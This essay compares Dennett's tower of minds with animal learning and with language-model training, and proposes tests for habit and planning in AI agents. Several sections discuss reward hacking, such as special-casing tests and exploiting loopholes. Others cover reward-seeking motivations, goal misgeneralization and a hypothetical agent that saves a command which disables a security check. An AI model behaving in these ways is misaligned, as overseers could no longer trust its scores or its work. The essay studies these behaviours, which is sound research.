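Dennett described Gregorian creatures as a subset of Popperian ones, which implies that they can all test actions in their heads. Godfrey-Smith objects that learning from others doesn't require that ability. He argues that a merely Skinnerian population could start copying blindly without first becoming Popperian, and he illustrates this with a model that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1989.

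In Rogers's model, some animals learn by trial and error, which is costly, and others copy whatever they see around them, which is cheap. From time to time the environment changes and the old behaviour stops working. With made-up numbers, let the right behaviour be worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Learners always find the right behaviour but pay 5 to do so, which leaves them with 5. Copiers pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. If a share p of the population are copiers and the environment changes with probability u in each generation, a copier's average chance q of being right is

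q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

The copier needs the environment to have stayed the same, which has a probability of 1 − u. It also needs to have copied an animal that was right. Learners always were, and other copiers were right only a share q of the time. If u is 0.2, the averages come out like this:

| Share of copiers | Copier's chance of being right | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
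| Almost none | 0.80 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 2.9 | 5 |

A rare copier does better than the learners around it, so copying spreads. Once copiers are very common, they mostly copy one another's outdated behaviour, and learners do better than copiers. The population settles at 75 per cent copiers, where everyone averages 5, the same as if nobody had ever copied. Rogers showed that this equality holds in his model more generally.

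Animals that copy others use what others do as a proxy for what works, and the proxy gets worse as more animals rely on it. Sweetness doesn't have this problem, because a fig contains the same amount of sugar however many birds like sweet things. Copying only those who seem to be doing well should help, but it makes apparent success the proxy.

Copying also occurs in animals with little social life. Godfrey-Smith cites reports of it in red-footed tortoises and stingrays, and a more disputed report in octopuses. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, and he thinks the ability almost certainly evolved several times. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that such animals may just be applying ordinary associative learning to what other animals do. If so, copying requires even simpler mechanisms than the objection implies.

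### A network above the Skinnerian rung

An animal can also be skilled with tools without the causal reasoning one might expect. New Caledonian crows are good with tools, but in Taylor's puzzle box task they failed to find the new action that two-year-old children found. This result counts against treating tool use as a sign that an animal can reason about causes, though one failed task can't prove that crows never do.

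Godfrey-Smith therefore keeps the lower part of the tower, adding classical conditioning to it, and replaces the upper part with a network. He names several of its abilities after thinkers who studied something similar:

| Kind of creature | What it can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carnapian | Learn abstract relations | Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects do so with new sizes |
| Pearlian | Work out from watching an event how to bring it about | Two-year-olds pass Taylor's test |
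| Mimetic | Copy others | Tortoises, stingrays |
| Tolmanian | Use an inner map | Honeybees find their way home after several kinds of disruption |
| Popperian | Test possible actions internally | People, and perhaps some mammals and birds |

An animal may have several of these abilities or only one, and the routes between them can divide and rejoin. Bees seem able to map, abstract and copy, but have so far shown no sign of a rich concept of causation. Godfrey-Smith admits that this picture assumes animals lack the abilities nobody has found in them, which is hard to show. Someone might yet discover a single innovation behind several branches.

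Dennett responded to worries of this kind in his published comment on Clatterbuck, who had asked how creatures could get from one rung to the next. He conceded that he had "skimped" on those transitions, but still regarded the four kinds as landmarks in an entirely gradual process. He also suggested that simple imitation could have given many species a net benefit before language, and that cooperation and shared attention could then have evolved alongside it. He thought that understanding comes from using words and isn't needed to start using them.

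This partly supports Godfrey-Smith. A tortoise that copies others isn't Gregorian in Dennett's sense, since it has no words and no tool that someone else designed, so it doesn't show that a creature can be Gregorian without being Popperian. But it does show that an animal can adopt another's solution without planning, an ability that fits none of Dennett's four categories. If his tower only describes what different minds can do, adding a category would fill the gap. If it is meant to give the order in which abilities must appear, the tortoise is a problem for the upper part of the tower.

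Most of the method for sorting proxies works whichever ability evolved first, because one can still ask what installed a proxy, what varies and what signal the test uses. A proxy may even move unexpectedly from a higher rung to a lower one. Godfrey-Smith mentions a 2014 report by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler that mice conditioned to fear an odour passed the fear on to their children and grandchildren through sperm. If that finding holds up, learning installed the proxy in the first generation and biological inheritance installed it in the next two.

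An agent that reaches one rung of the hierarchy doesn't necessarily have the abilities of every rung below it. A creature that copies, or a language model trained on human writing, may have picked up the results of other people's planning without being able to plan. If it uses a clever method to satisfy a proxy, an observer still has to check whether it would find another method if that one stopped working.

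## How AI training compares with selection and reinforcement

A language model picks up the results of people's planning during *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. Developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are random. They run huge amounts of text through it, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

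Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The text already contains the right word, so the network doesn't have to guess "Paris" and then be rewarded for it. Instead, a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of "Paris". The list of those effects is the *gradient*. *Gradient descent* uses it to adjust all the weights slightly so that "Paris" becomes more probable, then moves on to the next piece of text.

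Pretraining is instructive learning, because it doesn't try alternatives and discard the bad ones. It is close to what Godfrey-Smith calls Humean learning, since the network learns which words go together without any reward. Developers pretrain a network before training it by trial and error, the same order he proposes for evolution.

Dennett could reply, as he did about programs that follow fixed procedures, that people had already done the design work. Here those people would be the writers, who tried out ideas and sentences and discarded many of them before the text reached the network. That is a fair description of where the knowledge came from, but the network itself still learns without a generator or a tester.

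### Stages that generate and test

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, using the same calculation. Then they use reinforcement learning, which is Skinnerian learning applied to answers instead of lever presses. The model writes several answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and training changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

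*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) distinguishes rewards for the final outcome, such as a correct sum, from rewards for the steps that lead to it. The simplest outcome reward strengthens every step of a successful answer, including steps that contributed nothing, much as Skinner thought food strengthened whatever his pigeons happened to be doing when it arrived. Useless steps also appear in failed answers, which limits the problem if the model makes enough attempts.

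Some methods are harder to place. *Direct preference optimization*, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, without a separate model to score them. The answers may have been generated and tested long before the update. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes, say, 16 answers, a checker discards the failures, and gradient descent trains the model to imitate the rest. The update formula is the same as in pretraining, but the full procedure includes generating and testing answers.

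In evolutionary search, a programmer copies a network many times with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy as a whole, keeps the best few and copies those with new changes. Developers rarely train large language models this way, because testing enough variants of a network with billions of weights takes much more computation than calculating a gradient.

| Kind of training | What varies | What tests it | What remains |
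|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, and fine-tuning on examples | Nothing | Nothing | Weights that make the given text more likely |
| Direct preference optimization | Answers, often written before training | People's comparisons | Weights that favour the preferred answers |
| Rejection sampling | The model's answers | A checker | Weights that make the surviving answers more likely |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's answers | A score | Weights that make high-scoring answers more likely |
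| Evolutionary search | Whole networks | A score for each network | The best networks |

### One answer under three kinds of training

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the model has to find the answer itself. Suppose a single number z, called a *logit*, sets the probability p that a model gives a particular answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, p is 0.5. If z is −2.197, p is 0.1.

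In supervised training, which includes pretraining, the text contains the answer, and training raises the logarithm of p, the probability the model gives that answer. The gradient of log p with respect to z, the answer's logit, is 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1.

In reinforcement learning, suppose this answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. The expected reward is p × 1, and its gradient is

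p × (1 − p) × 1 = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09

The average gradient is ten times smaller than in supervised training because the model gives the answer only one time in ten. When it does, the update is the reward times 1 − p, which is 0.9, the same as in supervised training. The other nine times the reward is 0, so nothing changes, and the average is 0.09.

The difference grows as the answer gets rarer. The last two columns below show how many updates it takes to push p past 0.5 if each update adds the gradient (for reinforcement, the average gradient) to z.

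| Starting probability | Supervised gradient | Expected reinforcement gradient | Supervised updates | Reinforcement updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 6 | about 110 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 8 | about 1,000 |

As p approaches zero, the supervised gradient approaches 1 and the reinforcement gradient vanishes.

An evolutionary search could start with two copies of the model, one with z raised by 0.5 and one with z lowered by 0.5. They give the answer with probabilities of about 0.155 and 0.063. If each copy makes 1,000 attempts, the first earns about 155 rewards and the second about 63, so the search keeps the first. This moves z in the same direction as the gradient would, without calculating a slope. The same happens on average with many small random changes, so selection and gradient descent can produce similar models. But if neither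 copy ever gives the answer, both score zero and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

### Why a hack usually has to appear first

The same arithmetic applies to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure by means its designers did not intend. Suppose a programming task has a loophole that would earn full marks, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of using it on any attempt. In 10,000 attempts, the chance that the model uses it at all is about 1 per cent. If it never does, the reward for using the loophole has no effect on training. If the chance is one in a thousand per attempt, the model will almost certainly use the loophole at least once. Each use then makes the next more likely, so the behaviour can quickly become common.

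Pretraining helps set that starting probability. A model that has read programmers' complaints about colleagues who special-case their tests may try the trick early, while a model that hasn't might never discover it. A model that writes out its reasoning may also work out a loophole that no text describes.

Training can change the probability of answers the model has never given, because all its answers depend on the same weights. Rewarding a small shortcut, such as skipping a slow test, may make a larger one more likely before the model has tried it. Penalising an answer also shifts some of its probability to others, including ones the model has never given.

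### The proxies in each stage

Developers usually want the system to do a task as they intended, but none of these stages measures that directly. Pretraining uses human text as a proxy. If a popular misconception appears nine times as often as the correct version in similar passages, the best prediction gives the misconception a probability of 0.9.

For conversation and advice, developers often collect people's comparisons between answers and train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the one that agrees with them 60 per cent of the time. A common formula turns that into a difference in reward:

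0.6 = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so gap = 0.405

Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the agreeable answer. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, to limit how far the model moves from its starting behaviour. Training to completion multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. Here, with β = 0.1, that is about 58, so two answers that started out equally likely end up at 98 and 2 per cent, even though people only mildly preferred the agreeable one.

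For mathematics and programming, automatic checks can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against a set of tests. These are better proxies than approval, because a flattering explanation won't make a broken program run. But a program can pass the tests without working properly, for example by recognising the test inputs.

An evolutionary search over networks resembles Darwinian selection, but it selects networks by a score, whereas natural selection works directly through survival and reproduction. A network that scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure gets copied until the scoring changes.

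### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

Many arguments about AI risk compare training to evolution and the trained model to an organism. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which rejects the comparison, summarizes the argument as follows. Evolution resembles a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. People don't want to do well by evolution's measure, so AI systems won't want to do well by theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used human evolution in this way to argue that training hard on an exact measure doesn't give a system the goal of satisfying it.

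In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities), Steve Byrnes prefers a different comparison. He compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thought and action to the trained system. The comparison leaves out evolution because engineers do its job. Byrnes was mainly forecasting that people would design a powerful learning algorithm directly, as they had designed every earlier one. He expected this because learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles but take so long to run that an automated search over them would require a great deal of computation.

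In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects that evolution works on two levels and AI training mainly on one. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Evolution changes genes, and genes build a brain that does its own learning. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. What the brain has learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on. In AI training, gradient descent changes the network's weights directly.

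Pope also regards an ancient and a modern human as two separate training runs, because each learns from their own rewards in their own surroundings. He therefore rejects the usual story that evolution trained people in one environment and modern life then exposed their faulty goals. In his view, the difference between ancient and modern humans doesn't show what happens when developers train one system and then use it somewhere new.

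Pope's objection works well for a person's taste for ice cream, which develops as they eat it, but less well for the lower levels of Dennett's tower. Natural selection shaped a gull chick's first pecks directly, without any learning by the chick. A jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle is a fairly good example of behaviour shaped in one environment and used in another. The objection applies to evolution as the source of human values, but fixed responses like these remain a reasonable comparison for a model that no longer learns.

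Other critics dispute Pope's history or his conclusion. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. Pope's claim that other animals pass information between generations only through genes is certainly too strong, since some chimpanzees learn termite fishing from one another. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode of human evolution doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about anything else. It argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases.

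The choice of comparison affects what kind of proxy to expect. Evolution could not make early humans value reproductive success itself, because they had no concept of it for selection to work on. A language model is trained on text about its developers' aims, and about tests and rewards. This makes it easier for training to tie the model's behaviour to the intended target, but also to the score.

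### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a system that wants reward. He used "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. In his example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Such an agent behaves like the signal maximiser that preferred brain stimulation to food.

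Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes the network, and the worked gradient shows the basis of his argument. Reward enters the calculation as a number that multiplies the update. The network never has to receive that number or represent it. If the network solves a problem by checking its work and the answer scores 1, training strengthens whatever computations produced the answer. These may include a habit of checking without any representation of the score.

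In 2023 he added that the essay concerns "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions directly based on their results. In 2025, *AI Agent Behavioral Science* described one of these, proximal policy optimization, as the most widely used method in full reinforcement learning systems, so the essay still applies widely. It doesn't cover systems that programmers build to predict their future reward and choose whatever brings the most.

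Turner was right that reward isn't by definition a model's goal, but training might still make it the goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines which motivations would lead to behaviour that training strengthens. In the paper, a motivation is anything that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result, even one as modest as closing a bracket in a line of code. A model could score highly because it pursues reward, because it follows a collection of habits, or because doing well in training serves some unrelated long-term goal.

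Suppose one model is motivated to write working programs and another to pass the tests. When the tests are sound, both write the same programs and receive the same rewards and updates. If 2 per cent of the tasks have faulty tests that only a hack can pass, the first model averages 0.98 and the second averages 1, so training slightly favours the second. But a third model that special-cases odd-looking tests out of habit, without caring about reward, would also average 1. We therefore can't tell from a high score earned by hacking which motivation training produced.

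Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural possibility because it is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning to connect it to scoring well. The same is true of several closely related goals. *Physics of RL* examines when a given starting model and training process will produce a reward-seeker, assuming that patterns of thought that accompany high reward become more common. The starting model matters because, as with the loophole, reward can't strengthen a way of thinking that never occurs.

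Turner had used a similar point to support his own view. He reasoned that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, so reward could hardly strengthen thoughts about it. He has since conceded that this overlooked pretraining, which gives language models the concept of reward before reinforcement begins. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

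*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. If so, a model should become more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader as training goes on. The paper tests this prediction on four saved versions of a model from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had already found that reasoning about graders increased over that run. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that it is correct, because a model might think about the grader to work out what the task requires, or might use "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

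Any account based only on what training strengthens is also incomplete. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motivations. A system that thought about why it pursued high scores might decide to keep doing so or to stop, and its past rewards alone wouldn't determine which.

For language models, Turner's explanation of how reward works is better supported than his original doubts about what it could produce. A score can shape a model without becoming its goal, but a model that already has the concept of a score can also learn to pursue that score as a goal.

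### What counts as the creature

Whether a trained AI system resembles a Darwinian or a Skinnerian creature depends on what counts as the creature. An AI agent that fixes software, for example, tried many repairs during reinforcement training, and its weights changed to favour those that passed the checks. If the creature is the training run, it learned from reward, as a Skinnerian creature does, after a long period of instructive learning.

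When training ends, the company releases the model with frozen weights. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes learning goals from choosing actions, and points out that an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions after release, whereas people do both throughout their lives. If the creature is the frozen model, it resembles the jewel beetle in that failure doesn't change it, even after a thousand failed repairs.

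A trained language model can still adjust within a conversation, because what it reads affects what it writes next. Byrnes allowed that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, "sorta" learns in its earlier layers and applies the result in later ones. But he distinguished this from human learning, which keeps changing the brain while a person works on a problem.

The agent may also have tools and a notebook file. Suppose that on Monday it fails to install a program, then finds a command that works and saves it in the notebook. On Tuesday it reads the notebook and succeeds on the first try. The weights haven't changed, but the model and its notebook together have learned from a result. If a colleague had written the note, the agent would be using a borrowed solution, as a Gregorian creature does.

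The unit also determines where to look for a mistake. If the saved command works only because it switches off a security check, deleting the note may stop the agent from using it. But the agent may produce the same shortcut again, even with an empty notebook, if the shortcut is in the weights.

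## Testing a trained model for fixed responses, learning and planning

A simple experiment is to empty an agent's notebook and see whether it still takes the shortcut. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call the general version a *fresh start*, meaning a new conversation with nothing carried over. Behaviour that persists after a fresh start comes from the weights, while behaviour that disappears depended on text that the fresh start removed.

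Trained models are easier to experiment on than animals in one way. An experimenter can copy a model exactly, put the copies through different histories, and attribute any difference that persists across repeated runs to those histories. But a language model, unlike a rat, has been trained on descriptions of animal experiments and their results, so it may produce the expected behaviour just because that is how such descriptions continue.

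### Agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

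This resembles the dummy test for gull chicks. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so nobody could tell which the agent was pursuing until the experimenters moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues also distinguished two ways of missing the coin. An agent that dies or gets stuck may just lack skill, whereas one that reaches the end without the coin has the skill to finish the level but used it to pursue something else.

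An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, because the coin may lie on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small lead may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some effect on their behaviour.

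The result shows that the agents had learned to pursue a proxy, but not that their behaviour was a fixed response like a chick's first peck. An agent with a reflex to move right would run past the coin, and so would one that planned a route to the wall. One way to tell them apart would be to block the direct route, so that the agent has to go left first to reach the wall. An agent with only the reflex would push against the obstacle, while a skilled enough planner would go round it.

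Repeating the same level many times reveals little about an agent with frozen weights, since failure can't change them. But some agents have a memory that lasts through an episode, so the experimenter should run one set of repetitions with that memory kept and another with it cleared.

The mistake is easy to prevent in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent trained on these levels then collected coins placed anywhere. While the coin was always at the wall, reward couldn't favour coin-seekers over wall-seekers, just as selection in the gull chick calculation couldn't act on how chicks responded to cues that never occurred.

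*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a later application of the same idea to language-model agents, using grids that the researchers altered without making them harder. A mirrored map, for instance, has routes of the same length, so an agent that is heading for the goal should do equally well on it, while one that relies on a habit of turning right should do worse. The researchers first gave the agent ordinary tests of ability, since an agent that can't read the map will fail whatever its goal is. They also checked whether the agent's internal activity contained information about the goal before and after it reasoned. These tests go further than CoinRun, but an agent that passes could still be using a flexible rule, such as moving to whichever neighbouring square is closest to the goal, without simulating a route.

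### Improving with frozen weights

After a language model fails at a task, its *context* (the text it is currently processing) contains the attempt and its result, so the model can try a different action without any change to its weights.

Suppose a coding agent calls a library function in the way its training text did, and the call fails. Either a flaky test is to blame or a new version of the library has changed the function. Say the old call has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a right call still fails one time in five, and an outdated call always fails. One failure reduces the chance that the old call is right to

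(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64

and a second reduces it to 0.26. An agent that reasons this way should try again after the first failure and switch after the second.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment on small language models trained from scratch on games played by an ideal reasoner of this kind. After each failure, the models switched about as often as the ideal reasoner would. Reinforcement learning could then make them more stubborn or more responsive, depending on how often the right action succeeded under the original model and how much training the model got in which that action succeeded.

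Some researchers go further and say that language models carry out reinforcement learning inside the conversation, which they call *in-context reinforcement learning*. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Is Enough* with the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. After each attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they added the attempt and a score for each of its steps to the next prompt. A second copy of GPT-4.1, which didn't know the right answer either, gave the scores. In 50 attempts, the model solved 90 per cent of the problems. When it made its attempts independently, it solved 49 per cent, even though a perfect checker picked the best one.

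The model's gain doesn't seem to come from practice at varying its answers. When Song and colleagues told the model to try something different each time but gave it no rewards, it did significantly worse. In another test, models had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after the models' training ended, and the only feedback was a score for how well each attempt matched. Their attempts kept improving over 200 rounds, while independent sampling soon levelled off.

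Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reversed the rewards, a harsher test than removing them, so that the model saw its best attempts labelled as its worst. An animal that learned from reward should get worse under this treatment. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science laboratory, the model still did much better than when it saw no earlier attempts, and only slightly worse, if at all, than with true rewards. Random rewards also made almost no difference.

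Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same earlier attempts with each kind of label. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and task, seeing the attempts did not improve performance. True rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of the other 147. If the labels had made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards should have come first by chance in about a third of these cases, or 49. The number was probably so low because ties counted as insensitivity to reward, but 14 is no evidence that the models were using the rewards.

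The models seem to have been imitating. One model wrote a program matching one of ten earlier attempts 16 per cent of the time when it wasn't shown the attempts, and 34 per cent of the time when it was shown them without rewards. The match rate was 30.5 per cent with true rewards, and still about 27 per cent when all ten attempts were labelled as failures. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list made the model four times as likely to repeat it. The rewards did shift the model's choices in the right direction, but their effect was at most about 14 per cent as large as the effect of showing it the attempt.

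The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because they come mostly from different models and tasks. In the Game of 24, the model got four scores per attempt, while Kwon and colleagues gave one score for a whole program and did not test very large models. It is well established that language models can improve within a conversation, but much less clear that reward causes the improvement. Repeating the Game of 24 experiment with reversed scores would help test this.

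Even a model that did respond to the rewards might not be learning as a Skinnerian creature does. It can use the label "Reward: 3" as information that an attempt went well, just as a student can use the marks on an old exam paper without finding them rewarding. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports signals inside the language model Llama that resemble the prediction errors of reinforcement learning. But one of the paper's prompts described Llama as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", so Llama may have been working out what such an agent would do.

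*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by keeping the reward out of the text. A model would explore a maze, and after each choice the experimenters would push its internal activity in a direction they associate with things going well or badly for it. They would then stop pushing and check whether the model still headed for the squares where it had received the good push. Finally, they would swap the two pushes and check whether its preference reversed. If it did, the model would have learned from something more like an inner reinforcer than a written reward. However, the push might also make the model write gloomier or more cheerful text, which it would then read and could learn from.

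### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game responds, and plan a way to win in few moves. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the test set-up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from the Standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and the higher from one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the often repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8 per cent mixes the two set-ups,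 because the earlier model had used the Standard one. Within the Standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise.

These scores don't show how Astra wins. It may learn each game's rules from the results of its moves, plan well once it has guessed them, or recognise games similar to ones in its training. Its weights were the same in both set-ups, so the 37-point difference must come from what it carried from one move to the next. More written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the difference. TNW reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous set-up, 34 points above its score with maximum effort in the Standard one.

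ARC Prize also observed Astra writing down the rules of each game in a compact logical shorthand. These notes look like a written version of a Popperian creature's inner model, but Astra might write down rules and then ignore them. An experimenter could check by changing one rule in the notes, for example to "red doors open from the left". If Astra then approached red doors from the left, this would suggest that its choices depend on the notes. Changing the game but not the notes would show how quickly Astra corrects a model that has become false.

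### Robots built to simulate

Some machines are known to simulate because their builders gave them a simulator. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore described such robots in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) and sorted them by Dennett's tower. Some of the robots have a *consequence engine*, which contains a model of the robot's surroundings, a model of its body and an exact copy of its control program. The engine typically simulates each of 30 possible actions 10 seconds into the future, scores the results and passes them to the controller. It repeats this every half second, so it simulates five minutes of movement in each half second of real time.

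| Robot | What it does | Winfield and Blackmore's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Copybot | Watches other robots' movements and copies them | Darwinian |
| Copybot with reinforcement learning | Also learns from reward, with copying to speed it up | Darwinian and Skinnerian |
| Robot with a consequence engine | Simulates actions before choosing one | Darwinian and Popperian |
| Storybot (proposed) | Also describes its simulations aloud to robots that can run them | Darwinian, Popperian and Gregorian |

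The robots with a consequence engine are Popperian but not Skinnerian. They clear their memory at the end of each cycle and never learn from reward, so an artificial agent can plan without first being able to learn by trial and error. Winfield and Blackmore wonder whether robot intelligence could skip levels of the tower.

Their classification of the basic Copybots is less convincing. These robots copy new movements from one another, so their behaviour changes with experience, unlike a merely Darwinian creature's. Winfield and Blackmore rule out the Gregorian rung because the Copybots have no internal model, and the Skinnerian rung requires reward. Godfrey-Smith's category of mimetic creatures, which copy others, describes the Copybots better than any of Dennett's four.

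An observer may not be able to tell from a robot's behavior whether it is simulating the results of its actions. In one experiment, two robots with consequence engines had to pass each other in opposite directions. Four times out of five they passed smoothly, and one time in five both turned the same way and sidestepped back and forth before getting past. A robot with no simulator and a simple rule to swerve when something comes close could also pass smoothly, and perhaps sidestep in the same way. We know that the robots in the experiment were simulating only because we know how they were made.

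### Plans inside trained networks

Developers don't build a simulator into language models or most game-playing networks, so any planning these systems do must come from training. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether they plan. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 behaved like a planner on the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues published in 2011 to separate planning from habit in people. But GPT-3's training text may have included descriptions of the task and of the choices that good players make.

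Training on similar tasks can produce the same pattern without any such text. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained with a model-free method also behaved like a planner on a version of the two-step task. It had learned to adapt within an episode while its weights stayed the same. It could have learned to plan, or to follow a rule that works only on this task, such as "after a rare transition and a win, switch". Changing the task so that the rule fails would help to show which it had learned.

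A more direct method is to look for the plan inside the network and alter it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make a level impossible to finish, which gives a big advantage to a player who looks ahead.

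The researchers first trained *probes*, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity, to detect concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how plans formed in the agent's activity. A network may not use the information that a probe can read, so they also changed the plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed as a result. During training, the plans appeared at about the time the agent began to play better when given extra time to compute. The agent's planning method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

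This is good evidence that reward alone can turn a network into something like a Popperian creature, even by Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard, though it comes from one kind of agent in one game. The stricter standard is relevant because searching involves considering possible actions before choosing among them.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its language models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it, so the model does more than pick each word as it comes. But a writer can settle on "rabbit" because it is the obvious rhyme, then write a line that ends with it, without comparing the lines that other rhymes would lead to. Evidence that the model compared such lines would be a better sign of Popperian testing than evidence that it chose a word early.

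A model can also have an internal map without using it to plan. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion weights could infer relationships that nobody had stated. By altering the internal activity that linked items, the researchers planted false memories that changed the models' behaviour predictably. The models mostly stored links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, rather than building one overall map in advance. A creature with such links could use them to plan, or just to answer questions about what it has read.

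### Making a token worthless

Schulz and Scheuber propose an outcome-devaluation test for language-model agents to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, but they haven't run it. A version designed to identify habit and planning might work as follows.

In one test, an experimenter gives an agent two commands, one that fetches a blue token and one that fetches an amber token. The commands have invented names, so the agent's training text contains nothing about them. The experimenter trains the agent with a reward of 1 for either token, and saves one copy after brief training and another after long training. The experimenter then removes the commands and gives each copy tokens directly, with a reward of 0 for blue and 1 for amber, until it stops accepting blue ones. For half of the copies, amber is the worthless colour instead. Finally, the experimenter starts a new conversation in which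 both commands are available but the agent never sees a token or a score.

Suppose that copies with no devalued token choose the blue command on 50 of 100 trials. If copies that find blue worthless choose it on 12, and copies that find amber worthless choose it on 88, their choices depend on what each token is now worth. If all of them stay near 50, they are probably acting from habit, but there are other possibilities to check first:

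| Result of the test | Result of a further check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still uses the blue command | Accepts blue tokens when offered them | The devaluation failed |
| Still uses it after brief and long training | Can't match commands to tokens | Weak knowledge of what each command brings |
| Still uses it, but only after long training | Matches commands to tokens correctly | Habit |
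| Stops using it at once | Adjusts when the tokens change places | Planning |

The last check is necessary because an agent can pass a devaluation test without simulating anything. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the agent could store a summary of where each action usually leads, called a *successor representation*, and multiply it by the current value of each outcome. If the summary for the blue command is "blue token, every time" and the value of blue tokens drops to 0, the command's value immediately drops to 0 too.

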